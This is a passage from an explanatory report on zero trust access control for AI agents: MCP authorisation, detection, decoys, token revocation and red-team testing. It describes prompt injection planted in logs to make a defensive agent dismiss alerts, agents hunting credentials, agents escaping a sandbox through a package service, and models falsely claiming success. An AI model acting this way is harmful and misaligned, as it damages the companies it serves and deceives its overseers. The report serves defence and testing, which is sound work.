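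A gateway between the agent and its tools can do this. The agent proposes an action, and the gateway checks it against the grant before carrying it out. The gateway can also hold the credentials and add them to approved requests, so that the agent never sees them and can't reveal them. The agent should run in a sandbox that contains no other passwords or keys. Anthropic's results are a good reason to do this, since a model that goes looking for credentials won't find any there. For unvetted code, Segal recommends a disposable virtual machine, which also suits an agent that writes and runs programs.

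Simon Willison, a software developer, has proposed a rule for deciding which agents need the most attention. An agent is especially dangerous if it can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents an attacker from using planted instructions to steal data. The invoice agent can do the first two, so the company should block it from sending email or opening web addresses, since a web address can carry stolen data to the server that receives the request.

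### Human approval for actions nobody can undo

Even a narrow grant of authority isn't enough for some actions, such as deleting a backup, paying a new supplier or publishing a document, because their effects may be impossible to reverse. In the Binance case, the company couldn't simply cancel the transfers, although it and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

People should approve these actions and few others. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes 15 seconds, its user spends 100 minutes a day approving them all and will soon stop reading the requests. If only eight of the actions are irreversible, approving just those takes two minutes.

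The gateway should write the approval request, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment to a thief as a routine refund. The request should show the exact recipient and amount, and the approval should cover only that payment, so a change to either detail needs new approval. The approver should confirm on a device the agent doesn't control and, for large sums, touch a security key. The company should choose an approver who knows whether the payment is right, because these steps don't help otherwise.

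### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to data and services. An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a document store, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. The current rules are in the protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026), dated 28 July:

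1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find its authorisation server and, ideally, which permissions the request needs.
2. The user logs in at the authorisation server and approves the access.
3. The client receives an access token for that one MCP server and sends it with every request.
4. The server checks that the token was issued for it. It must reject tokens meant for other services, and must not pass them on.

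The last rule applies the earlier advice not to forward a token down a chain of services. The July revision also forbids a client from reusing its own credentials with a different authorisation server.

The specification leaves several other gaps for companies to close. Authorisation is optional, so a company can run an MCP server without it. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the client follow different rules and take their credentials from the computer's environment. Those credentials may be long-lived API keys. The access tokens are bearer tokens rather than sender-constrained ones.

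Permissions can also grow during a session. If the client lacks permission for a new request, it can ask for a "step-up", a new token with more access. It asks for the new permission together with all the earlier ones so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. This undermines task grants, because access from earlier tasks carries over to later ones. An agent that does ten unrelated tasks in one session, each with three different resources, could end up with access to all 30. A company can avoid this by starting each task with a fresh token.

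MCP permissions are often broad as well. One called "files:read" may cover every file on the server that the user can open, even if the agent needs only one invoice. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client request permission for a single action on a single document, but the MCP specification doesn't list it among the standards it is based on. Until servers support something like it, the gateway has to enforce the narrower limit.

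For companies, the main recent change is an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Its maintainers declared it stable on 18 June in a post of the same name on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). Without it, each employee approves each server separately, and the security team has no central record. With the extension, the company's identity provider decides. The extension's documentation describes the exchange:

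1. The employee logs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider, and the application receives a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the access, it issues a second signed statement, addressed to that server's authorisation server.
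4. The authorisation server checks the second statement and exchanges it for an access token.

According to MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026), these steps are based on two standards, RFC 8693 (OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange) and RFC 7523, which covers trading a signed statement for a token. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also support it, as do servers from Atlassian, Figma and several other companies.

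The extension gives a company one place to approve servers and one record of who may use them. It also stops employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But it grants access according to the groups and roles the employee already has. In the invoice example, the agent could get access to everything the employee can use on each approved server, which is close to the first row of the table. The employee also no longer sees a consent screen for each server, so a hijacked application might request access to a server it doesn't need without anyone noticing. Administrators should write policies for the application as well as for the employee, and approve fewer servers for agents that read outside text.

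### New standards or existing controls

People who want new identity standards for agents point out that existing standards assume a fairly stable set of users and programs. A company may start thousands of agents in a day and stop each one after a few minutes. The access an agent will need may not be clear when it starts, and it may call agents that belong to other companies. NIST took up these problems in its February concept paper, which drew over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

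Others think that companies mainly need to apply the controls they already have. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that business systems have long supported background work and delegated processing, although agents may make both more common. It presents the July changes to MCP as a clearer way to use existing OAuth mechanisms for long tasks. NIST leans the same way. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the proposed project as adapting modern identity and access management to agents. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, took a middle position in 2025. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* found that current standards work for agents within one organisation but fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or work for long periods without their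 users.

Within a single company, the case for existing controls is strong because separate accounts, token exchange, the overlap rule and approval of payments all use technology that was available before agents were common. Existing controls could also have helped at Binance. A sender-constrained deployment token would not have worked from the second engineer's computer, although the attackers might still have used it from the first. A narrower permission or a second person's approval of each deployment would have been better.

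Existing standards are weaker in two areas. When an agent calls another company's agent, each side needs to know whose authority the other is using and how far it extends, but the two authorisation servers may represent the same permission differently. The standards also have no agreed way to express the purpose of a task. A token can authorise the invoice agent to add a note to one payment record until 3 p.m., but no signature can prove that the note is honest.

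A company can give each agent an account, an owner and a short list of permissions before either problem is solved. It can reasonably wait to let its agents accept instructions from other companies' agents, or for now let them accept only requests that a person checks.

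## Detecting misuse and revoking access in time

Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with a hijacked agent or a stolen credential, but the company still has to notice the misuse and withdraw the access before the intruder has finished. The policy decision point handles much of this because every request passes through it.

### How the policy engine weighs evidence

In SP 800-207, a "trust algorithm" is the method a policy engine uses to reach its decisions. The document classifies these algorithms by how they combine evidence and whether they use history.

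A criteria-based engine approves a request only if it meets every condition set for the resource. A score-based engine weights each piece of evidence and compares the total score with a threshold for that resource. If the score is too low, the engine can refuse the request or reduce the access, for instance by letting someone read a file but not change it.

Suppose the payroll application requires 70 points out of 100. A login with a security key earns 40 points, a healthy laptop 30, a usual location 15 and usual behaviour 15. An employee working from a hotel loses the points for location, scores 85 and keeps access. An intruder who controls the laptop at the employee's home and starts copying records at night loses the points for behaviour and also scores 85. The intruder keeps access too, because the login and the healthy laptop earn enough points to make up for the unusual behaviour, which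 is the only evidence that something is wrong.

A criteria-based engine that required usual behaviour would have stopped the intruder, but also an employee doing the annual accounts, who has good reason to open more records than usual. A sensible compromise is to make a few conditions compulsory, such as a managed device and a sender-constrained token, and score the rest.

Engines also differ in whether they consider past activity. A singular engine evaluates each request alone, which is faster, but it can miss an attack that stays within the user's role. A contextual engine compares the request with the user's recent activity, so it needs a stored record for every principal, which the gateways have to keep up to date. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual engines where the infrastructure allows them. In one of their examples, an accountant who normally works office hours tries to open the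 financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar place, and the engine requires stronger proof of identity.

They also warn that a new engine will refuse some legitimate requests, so the company needs a period of tuning. The document does not discuss two risks during this period. Staff will hear complaints from employees who can't work but may not know when intruders get through, so they may lower the thresholds too far. If an intruder is already inside, the engine may also learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

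### Evidence an intruder can imitate

A laptop's health report is weak evidence once an intruder controls the operating system. A security chip makes the report harder to fake by signing a record of the software that the machine loaded at startup, but that record doesn't show whether an intruder took over a program after startup. The engine should therefore give little weight to a report that a device is healthy and a lot of weight to a report that it isn't, since an intruder has no reason to fake a problem.

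Behavioural scores measure how closely a request resembles past ones. An intruder who works from the employee's own laptop, during office hours and at the employee's usual pace, will get a good score. An AI attacker can learn that pace from the employee's mailbox and calendar, and can wait between requests to match it.

Rose and colleagues write that a contextual engine can help against an attacker who stays close to a normal set of requests. The engine can detect this attacker only if the attacker eventually has to do something unusual, but it can still slow down an attacker it doesn't detect. A thief who copies 25 personnel records a day to avoid an alert needs 200 working days to copy 5,000.

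An AI agent's behaviour changes with each task, so it's better to compare its requests with its task grant than with its history. If the invoice agent has permission for three resources and asks for a fourth, the engine can detect the change without a score.

The most useful evidence comes from systems that the intruder doesn't control, or depends on something the intruder doesn't have:

- The identity provider's records may show that it never issued a token, or the gateway's records may show one session in use in two cities.
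- A touch on a security key requires somebody to be present.
- A separate system may hold a reason for the request. If a support worker opens a customer's record, there should be a ticket that the customer opened earlier. An intruder with only the worker's account can't easily create one.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate ones. On an average day, it raises

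10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alerts

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Only about 1 alert in 1,050 is real. If an analyst takes five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes 833 hours a day, which requires more than a hundred analysts on eight-hour shifts.

Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alerts than real ones. Catching more of the malicious requests barely helps, because a detector that caught all 10 would still raise about 1,000 false alerts for every real one. To make half of its alerts real, the company would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about one in a million.

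Combining signals can bring it much closer to that. Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both flag the same request.

| Rule | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Both detectors, with independent errors | 9.0 | 10 | Nearly half |
| Both detectors, with partly shared errors | 9.0 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |

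The second row assumes that the two detectors make mistakes for unrelated reasons, but an employee on a business trip may set off alerts for both an unusual location and unusual hours. The third row assumes that one in ten of the first detector's false alerts also sets off the second. Most of the benefit is then lost, although the company still has only a tenth as many alerts to check. It should therefore combine signals from different sources, such as a gateway record and a missing support ticket, rather than two measures of the same trip.

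The real alerts may also depend on one another. An intruder who has learned to avoid one behavioural detector will probably avoid a similar one, so the company then catches fewer than nine.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real, but no employee or program has any reason to use it. A company might put a fake API key in a configuration file or create an administrator account that nobody needs. Almost no legitimate requests involve the decoy, so the company avoids most of the base-rate problem.

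Some false alarms remain, because a security scanner or a curious employee may try a decoy key. Suppose this happens once a month and a real intruder uses a decoy once a year. Then one alarm in 13 is real, and the company has 13 alarms a year to check instead of 3.65 million.

Decoys work particularly well against an attacker that tries everything it finds. At Hugging Face, the agents read one stored object that held 136 keys. If six of the keys in such an object were decoys, an intruder who tried 20 at random would have a 62% chance of using a decoy and setting off an alarm, and trying all 136 would make an alarm certain. A careful attacker might avoid keys with no recent activity, so decoys should have a plausible history.

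A decoy credential must not open anything valuable, and its alarm must go to a system the intruder can't administer. Decoys fail if the intruder never needs another credential. In the Salesloft Drift case, the intruder needed only the stolen token to export Cloudflare's support cases. A decoy key in one of those cases might have warned Cloudflare before it learned of the theft six days later, but only if the intruder had tried the key.

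### From an alert to a closed session

After an alert, the company has to take several steps before the intruder loses access:

1. The policy engine or a person decides to withdraw the access.
2. The identity provider ends the user's session and revokes the refresh tokens.
3. The identity provider notifies every service that accepts its tokens.
4. Each service refuses the existing access token, closes open connections and cancels jobs that the user started, such as a large export.
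5. The policy administrator instructs the gateway to close the path to the resource.

SP 800-207 also allows a milder response, in which the policy administrator pauses the session until the user logs in again. This usually stops a thief who has only a token.

Many networks lack the third step. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German security firm ERNW, describes the consequence in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. If an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, a thief can still use an existing access token for up to 90 minutes.

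A service could avoid this delay by checking the token with the identity provider at every request, but Microsoft considers that too resource-intensive at its scale. Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes, but its *Continuous access evaluation* reports that this "blunt object" approach made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

Microsoft's alternative, continuous access evaluation, sends information in both directions between Entra ID and participating services. Entra ID notifies a service when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's sessions, or when its own risk system flags the user. The service then refuses the user's token even if it hasn't expired, and the user's application has to return to Entra ID, which rechecks all the conditions. The service can also report to Entra ID that a request has come from a different network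 address.

Companies that use several vendors need a common format for such messages. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of three standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system, the transmitter, sends signed messages about security events to another, the receiver. According to slides from the developer conference FOSDEM, the transmitter can deliver the messages or the receiver can collect them, and the receiver acknowledges each one. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines the messages about sessions, and the third standard, RISC, covers whole accounts.

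*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "robotic users" as well as people, so a company can use the same messages for service accounts and AI agents. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes three uses that should work the same way across products: ending a session, reporting a changed credential, and reporting that a device no longer meets the company's rules. A product doesn't have to support all three, so buyers should ask which ones it supports.

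Each service sets its own policy for responding to a message, according to the identity vendor SGNL, so sending one doesn't by itself end a session. After a password change, for example, one service may require a new login while another lets the user continue with limited access. The company should check how each service responds, especially to a message that a session has ended.

The messages also create a new trust relation. An intruder who controls the transmitter could log out everyone in the company, or could stop the messages so that revoked sessions stay open. A lack of messages could mean either that there is nothing to report or that the connection is broken, so each service should regularly request a test message and raise an alarm if none arrives.

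### What continuous evaluation covers

ERNW tested how many of Microsoft's own services support continuous evaluation. Of the 740 services whose tokens it could inspect, only 33, or about 4.5%, showed support. These included the main email, document and chat services, but ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, where companies store secrets, or in Azure Storage.

A service that supports the feature isn't always protected, because the application sets whether each token uses it. Insinuator points out that a thief with an unprotected refresh token can request an ordinary access token. Microsoft offers no public way for other companies' services to join, and the feature doesn't cover guest accounts.

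ERNW also measured how quickly four main services refused a token after an event. SharePoint Online and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online, which handles email, often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Rules about network location took effect immediately every time. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the figures are rough, but they are consistent with Microsoft's statement that a notice may take up to 15 minutes.

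Changes to a user's group memberships can take up to a day to reach the services, so an administrator who removes an intruder's account from a powerful group should also revoke the account's sessions.

Microsoft combines faster revocation with longer token lifetimes, letting some tokens last up to 28 hours instead of about one. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, defends this approach, arguing that a short-lived token is worse if nobody can cancel it before it expires. ERNW objects that a stolen token could work for 28 hours if no event triggers its revocation.

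Each argument is correct under different conditions. If the thief has only the access token, a long-lived token is safer only when the company detects the theft and revokes the token within the hour that a short-lived one would have lasted. A company that often takes longer should keep its tokens short-lived. It can do this by setting how often users must log in again, which brings the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026).

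### How much time the intruder has left

The time for which a stolen token remains useful, counted from its first misuse, is

time left = the shorter of *L* and (*D* + *C* + *P*)

*L* is the token's remaining life, including any renewals the intruder can obtain. *D* is the time until the company detects the misuse, *C* is the time it takes to decide, and *P* is the time until the decision takes effect at the service.

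In a slow case, an intruder starts using a token at 10 p.m. on a Friday, 20 hours before it expires. An analyst finds the alert at 7 a.m. and spends 45 minutes confirming it and getting permission to act. The revocation notice takes the full 15 minutes that Microsoft allows for, so the intruder loses access at 8 a.m., after ten hours.

In a fast case, the token has 40 minutes left. After 20 seconds, the intruder tries a decoy credential from the same session. A rule ends the session 10 seconds later, and the notice takes effect after another 30 seconds.

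The last column below uses 350 actions an hour, the planning rate from the earlier discussion of token lifetimes.

| Case | *L* | *D* | *C* | *P* | Time left | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 hours | 9 hours | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 hours | 3,500 |
| Fast | 40 minutes | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 6 |
| Fast, but the service accepts no notices | 40 minutes | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | Never | 40 minutes | 233 |

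In the slow case, instant notices would save only 15 minutes out of ten hours. Detection takes up 90% of the time, so the company should improve detection first. Ten hours is twice as long as the fastest model needed to gain administrator control in Zero Energy. In the fast case, the notice takes up half of the total time.

Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, is an example of the third case. Microsoft says that without continuous evaluation, the service may take up to an hour to respond after somebody deletes a user's account. Detecting misuse quickly does little good at such a service unless a gateway in front of it can close the connection.

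Even a response within one minute is sometimes too slow. The export from Cloudflare took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so a one-minute response could have interrupted it. But the agents at Hugging Face got administrator rights on two clusters within a second. No alert can stop a step that fast, so the company has to prevent it with narrower permissions or build in a delay. For example, a service could wait ten minutes before running any bulk export or activating any new administrator account, to give detection time to work.

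### Which responses to automate

A person can't reliably decide within ten seconds, so the fast case requires automation. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why automation is harder for defenders than for attackers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's observation that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

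Martin summarises the argument that an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, such as the exploit working or the malware contacting its owner, while a defender often has no such signal. A wrong defensive action can also damage the systems it was meant to protect, for example when a patch takes down the VPN, whereas a failed attack does the attacker little harm. Chismon therefore thinks that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that some directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that takes down the same systems, except that the board can reprimand the defenders.

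The argument is strong for patches and firewall changes but weaker for revocation. The company can confirm within seconds that a service refuses the token, and ending one session causes little disruption, though the company can't confirm as quickly whether the user was an intruder.

Chismon proposes judging each kind of automated action by five criteria. For revocation, these are reach (how many people and systems it affects), impact (how much harm it does if it is wrong), criticality (how important those systems are), predictability (how well the company knows what will happen) and reversibility (how easily staff can undo it). The table applies them to three responses.

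| Test | End one session | Disable a service account | Shut off the identity provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One user | Every program that uses the account | Everyone |
| Impact if wrong | A new login, perhaps some lost work | A failed job, such as the salary run | Most work stops |
| Criticality | Usually low | Depends on the programs | Highest |
| Predictability | High | High only if the company knows what uses the account | Low, because few companies have tried it |
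| Reversibility | The user logs in again | Staff turn it back on and repeat failed jobs | May take hours and need emergency accounts |
| Who should decide | A rule | A rule for well-understood accounts, otherwise the owner | Two named people |

**Ending one session** is safe to automate, but not every alert should trigger it. If the 10 million daily requests come from 20,000 employees, a rule that relied on the single detector would wrongly log out the average employee every other day. Requiring two detectors with independent errors to agree would reduce this to about ten wrongful logouts a day across the company, which is easy to tolerate. For people whose work can't stop, such as control room operators, the rule should alert a supervisor instead.

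Disabling a service account can stop a business process that nobody knew depended on it. The map of principals and links described earlier shows which programs use the account. For accounts that are not fully mapped, the company can automate a smaller step, such as blocking requests from new addresses or preventing bulk exports. It can also page the owner and disable the account if nobody answers within five minutes. This gives the owner a chance to object without letting the intruder keep access if the page goes unanswered.

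Restoring an account that was disabled by mistake can take longer than disabling it. Microsoft warns that after an administrator re-enables a disabled user, SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40 minutes. A company should measure this delay for its service accounts before it decides that disabling them is easy to reverse.

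**Shutting off the identity provider** fails nearly every test, so people should decide whether to do it. They need to decide within minutes, so who may decide and on what evidence must be agreed beforehand. In the meantime, a rule can block changes to administrators, signing keys and federation settings, which prevents some of the worst damage and lets everyone else keep working.

An attacker could also turn automated responses against the company by setting off alerts from many employees' accounts, locking out the security team just before the main attack. The company should exclude its emergency accounts from these automated responses and limit how many sessions they can end, say to 50 in ten minutes. An intruder with more than 50 accounts would benefit from that limit, so reaching it should page somebody immediately.

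### The case for acting faster

The NCSC itself wants more automation and is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency's reason, quoted in The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, is that attackers could "move at machine speed and greater scale, reducing opportunities for detection and response". According to Computer Weekly, some of the agents could work without a person.

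Most of the evidence for AI-assisted defence concerns finding flaws and sorting alerts. A British official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* says the government is finding vulnerabilities that would have taken weeks or months to find. The security company e2e-assure uses several AI agents at once to examine data from devices, networks and logins, then passes their joint assessment to an analyst. Its *Agentic AI in the SOC* gives an average detection time of 13 minutes across the company's customers, but this is the vendor's own figure, with no comparison group, and an average can hide some very slow cases.

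If the figure is roughly right, it strengthens the case for automating the decision as well. If detection takes 13 minutes, a notice takes 30 seconds, and a person takes 45 minutes to decide, the decision takes up more than three-quarters of the intruder's time. The intruder could take about 340 actions in total. A rule that acts in ten seconds would cut this to about 80. At Hugging Face, AI helped to detect the intrusion, but the response still waited for people.

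The automated decision can come from a fixed rule instead of AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues against fighting AI with AI and points out that fast, autonomous attacks are old. The WannaCry ransomware spread by itself in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. The comparison is limited because WannaCry relied on one flaw that a patch could fix, while an AI attacker can try something else. Even so, a rule that ends any session in which someone uses a decoy credential is fast, cheap and easy to explain to a board.

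Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM agents security duality* that the AI agents companies use for defence also become part of the attack surface. An agent that investigates alerts has to read logs, which contain text that the attacker wrote, such as file names and web requests. The attacker could plant an instruction there that leads the agent to dismiss the alert or disable the wrong account. The agent should therefore have permission only to read and recommend, and a separate rule should limit which recommendations take effect without a person's approval.

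This fits Chismon's advice to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) adds that many defences are delayed by approvals and budgets, which no product can supply. For revocation, managers can remove much of this delay by approving a short list of automatic responses in advance and accepting responsibility for any mistakes.

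Before letting an AI system act on its own, a company can record what the system would have done and compare this with its analysts' decisions. The trial has to be long, because even after 300 correct recommendations in a row, the error rate could still be about 1%. That rate might be acceptable for ending sessions, but it would be too high for disabling service accounts at a company with 2,000 of them.

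## Testing whether the design holds

Companies buy zero trust products so that an intruder who takes over one principal can reach little, and only briefly. A company can install and correctly configure a gateway, an identity provider and a monitoring system and still lack this protection, for example because a build job can read every password. To test for it, someone has to start from one principal and try to get further. In an authorised assumed-breach exercise, the company gives a tester a foothold and records how far the tester gets and how long the access lasts.

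The US military runs many exercises in which "red teams" play the attacker. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a report by the Defense Department's office for operational testing (DOT&E), covers those held at nine combatant commands and four services in the 2023 fiscal year. The outer defences worked at most of them, but red teams that got inside generally succeeded. Testing only the outer defences would therefore have given many of these organisations a misleadingly good result.

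### Agreeing the limits

Before the exercise, whoever is responsible for the systems approves in writing which ones the tester may enter, from which starting points, on which dates and with what goal. The company can approve a test of what a supplier's access grant opens in the company's systems, but only the supplier can approve a test of its own systems. According to DOT&E, limited access to cloud providers' infrastructure had kept the Defense Department from independently assessing commercial clouds, even though some of its contracts require such tests. A company should negotiate the right to test before it signs a contract.

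The exercise should stop at once if:

- the tester reaches a system outside the agreed scope
- a service that customers or staff depend on slows down or fails
- anyone finds signs of a real intruder
- the tester loses track of a credential or program that the exercise put on the network.

Few people should know about the exercise in advance, so that the security team responds as it would to a real intruder. One member of the team should know, so that they can stop the others from shutting down much of the company in response to a test.

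An intruder could still use any system that the company excludes from testing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates the testing behind only 16 of 26 evaluations of military systems as fully adequate. The limitations it lists include networks that were off-limits to cyber testing, safety restrictions, and test systems that differed from the ones in use. A company will have good reasons to exclude some systems, such as a hospital's patient monitors. It can test a copy of such a system instead, and the final report should describe the original as untested rather than safe.

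Test equipment shouldn't weaken the network. In NIST's laboratory, Borchert and colleagues checked the defences with software that imitates attackers. They controlled it over a separate management network so that they wouldn't have to add exceptions to the access policies they were testing. They also built an isolated area where they could try destructive actions on a copy of a system.

### Choosing where the tester starts

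An exercise that always starts from an employee's laptop will miss routes that begin elsewhere. The table gives four useful starting points.

| Starting principal | What the tester receives | What the tester should reach | A result that needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee laptop | An ordinary account on a managed laptop | That employee's applications | A colleague's records or an administrator's tools |
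| Build job | Permission to edit one job | The deployment service, for one application | The secret store or another team's application |
| Supplier's grant | A test identity with the supplier's permissions | The records the supplier needs | A bulk export or a way into another system |
| AI agent | The ability to supply a document the agent reads | The resources in the agent's task grant | An action outside the grant, or data leaving the company |

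Separate test identities make the tester's activity easy to pick out in the logs. But a new account may have far fewer permissions than an employee's, so the company should give it the same permissions as a long-serving employee who has changed departments.

### Recording, repairing and repeating

For each system reached, the tester records the time, the principal used and the permission that allowed the step. The security team separately records which steps raised an alert and when it ended the tester's access. The tester can prove they reached a database without copying customer data by reading a harmless marker that the company planted there.

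Staff then compare the tester's route with the company's map of principals and links. If a link the tester used was on the map, somebody had accepted or overlooked it. If it was missing, staff should find out why, because the inventory is probably missing other links for the same reason. For instance, if a build job has too much access, they should check every job made from the same template.

After the repair, the tester retries the old route and then looks for a new one from the same starting point. Staff confirm that normal work still runs and revoke every credential the exercise used. DOT&E says commands almost always do better in later assessments, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they would do equally well against an attacker who tried something different.

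DOT&E gives some red teams much longer than the usual one or two weeks so that they can look around quietly and find subtler weaknesses. A company limited to a short exercise can save time by giving the tester its map.

### When the tester is an AI system

Repeating a test with an AI system is cheap, and it is necessary because the same model can perform very differently from one run to the next. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones was about 30%. If a model has that chance of finding a certain route in each run, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, and six runs will all miss it about 12% of the time.

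In their replication report for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) explain that they repeated two-hour runs until two in a row produced no new leads and no newly compromised accounts. No model needed more than six runs, so they gave every model six. With one pair of OpenAI models, planning rounds ranged from 25 to 66, and the most expensive run cost almost four times as much as the cheapest.

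Their rule works for comparing models, but it is too lenient for declaring a network safe, because two runs in a row would miss that 30% route about half the time. Even ten failed runs are fairly weak evidence, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty.

Happe and Cito advise rebuilding the test network after every run, because the AI changes and damages it. Rebuilding also keeps runs independent, since a later run could otherwise use an account that an earlier one created.

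An AI tester should start on a copy of the network that contains no working credentials and has no route to the internet or to live systems. Happe and Cito's setup has an option to disable the attacking machine's outside connection, so that the model's commands can't leave the lab. The isolation must also cover supporting services, such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped. If the model runs at an outside provider, only the program that controls the model should be able to contact that provider, not the machine that carries out the model's commands.

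A person can then check whether the routes the AI found also exist on the live network. This is safer than releasing the AI on live systems, but it will miss routes that exist only on those systems, such as a forgotten exception to an access rule. A company that accepts the risk of a live test needs a gateway outside the model that enforces the test's scope, credentials that expire when the exercise ends, and a person watching throughout who can revoke those credentials with one command. The company should try that command before the test starts.

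The company also has to check what the AI reports, since models sometimes claim to have succeeded when they haven't. In *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), AI attackers worked through chains of nine or ten tasks, and each task counted only if evidence from the network met a preset condition. A second AI judged the evidence, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand for some of the runs. A company can get similar evidence with less effort by planting a marker.

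Mamun and colleagues found that AI attackers completed more tasks when an expert had written the plan, though they still failed often. A test in which the AI does all the planning may therefore understate the threat from an intruder who knows the company. Using a plan from the company's own engineers in some runs would help account for this. The logs of these runs describe working routes into the network, so they need the same protection as the secret store.

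### Four measures and a scorecard

Four measures cover most of what a reviewer needs:

- **Blast radius per starting principal** is the number of systems reached from each starting point, with any critical ones listed by name. The exercise gives a minimum, because a better tester might get further. A search of the map usually gives a higher figure, and the reviewer should ask for both.
- **Share of credentials that are bound and short-lived** counts those that work only with a private key and also expire within a set limit. The company divides this by the number of all credentials that its services still accept. A token doesn't count as short-lived if its holder can keep renewing it without a new check.
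- **Time to revoke** runs from the first misuse until the last service refuses the credential. The slowest case is more informative than the average, because an intruder can keep using whichever service is slowest to respond.
- **Unexpired exceptions** are all the exceptions to the access rules that are still in force, including those without an end date.

The following scorecard uses invented figures for a company with 200 systems and 2,000 credentials. It compares two exercises run a year apart by the same tester, who had the same amount of time for each.

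| Measure (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reached from an employee laptop | 60 | 8 |
| Systems reached from a build job | 140 | 138 |
| Systems reached from a supplier's grant | 35 | 4 |
| Systems reached from an AI agent | 48 | 6 |
| Credentials that are bound and short-lived | 400 (20%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Slowest time to revoke | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| Unexpired exceptions | 90 | 15 |

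The share of safe credentials improved the most, but an intruder who starts from a build job can still reach almost everything. The company converted 1,400 credentials, most of which give access to only one or two minor systems. The 200 it did not convert include an old deployment key with administrator rights on every cluster. If replacing that key cut the build job's reach from 138 systems to 11, the share of safe credentials would rise only from 90% to 90.05%.

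Averages can mislead in the same way. The average reach from the four starting points fell from 71 systems to 39, but an attacker needs only the starting point that reaches the most systems. The company should report that starting point's reach separately and work on reducing it next.

Staff can also improve some of these figures without making the network safer. For instance, merging twenty narrow exceptions into one broad one would lower the count but increase the exposure. A reviewer should therefore read the remaining exceptions as well as count them. Changing the starting points between exercises also helps, so that staff don't repair only the routes they expect the tester to try.

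### What maturity models and laboratory builds can show

Many companies measure their progress with CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model*. The model divides the work into five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and data) and three capabilities that apply to all of them, such as automation. For each pillar, it gives examples of four stages: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. The model is useful for planning and for explaining a budget to a board, and CISA presents it as one of many possible roadmaps. CISA has since archived the model's web page and warns that archived content may be out of date.

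A maturity rating can't show how far an intruder would get. SecurityWeek quotes CISA as saying that each pillar can progress at its own pace until the pillars need to be coordinated. An intruder's route usually crosses several pillars, perhaps from a laptop to a build job to a database. A company could be at the advanced stage in all five pillars and still have the old deployment key from the scorecard.

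NIST's 19 example networks show whether real products can work together to make and enforce access decisions. Borchert and colleagues demonstrated that a network could end a session when a device stopped meeting the company's rules. The three earliest builds left out stolen credentials and calls between services, but the final thirteen covered every planned use case.

The work also revealed problems that a list of products would not show. Large zero trust networks often have several policy decision points that don't share information. One may have evidence that a device is unsafe while another has evidence that its user is behaving suspiciously, but neither has enough evidence on its own to refuse a request. Access rules are also scattered across these products, so Borchert and colleagues advise companies to record where they configured each rule.

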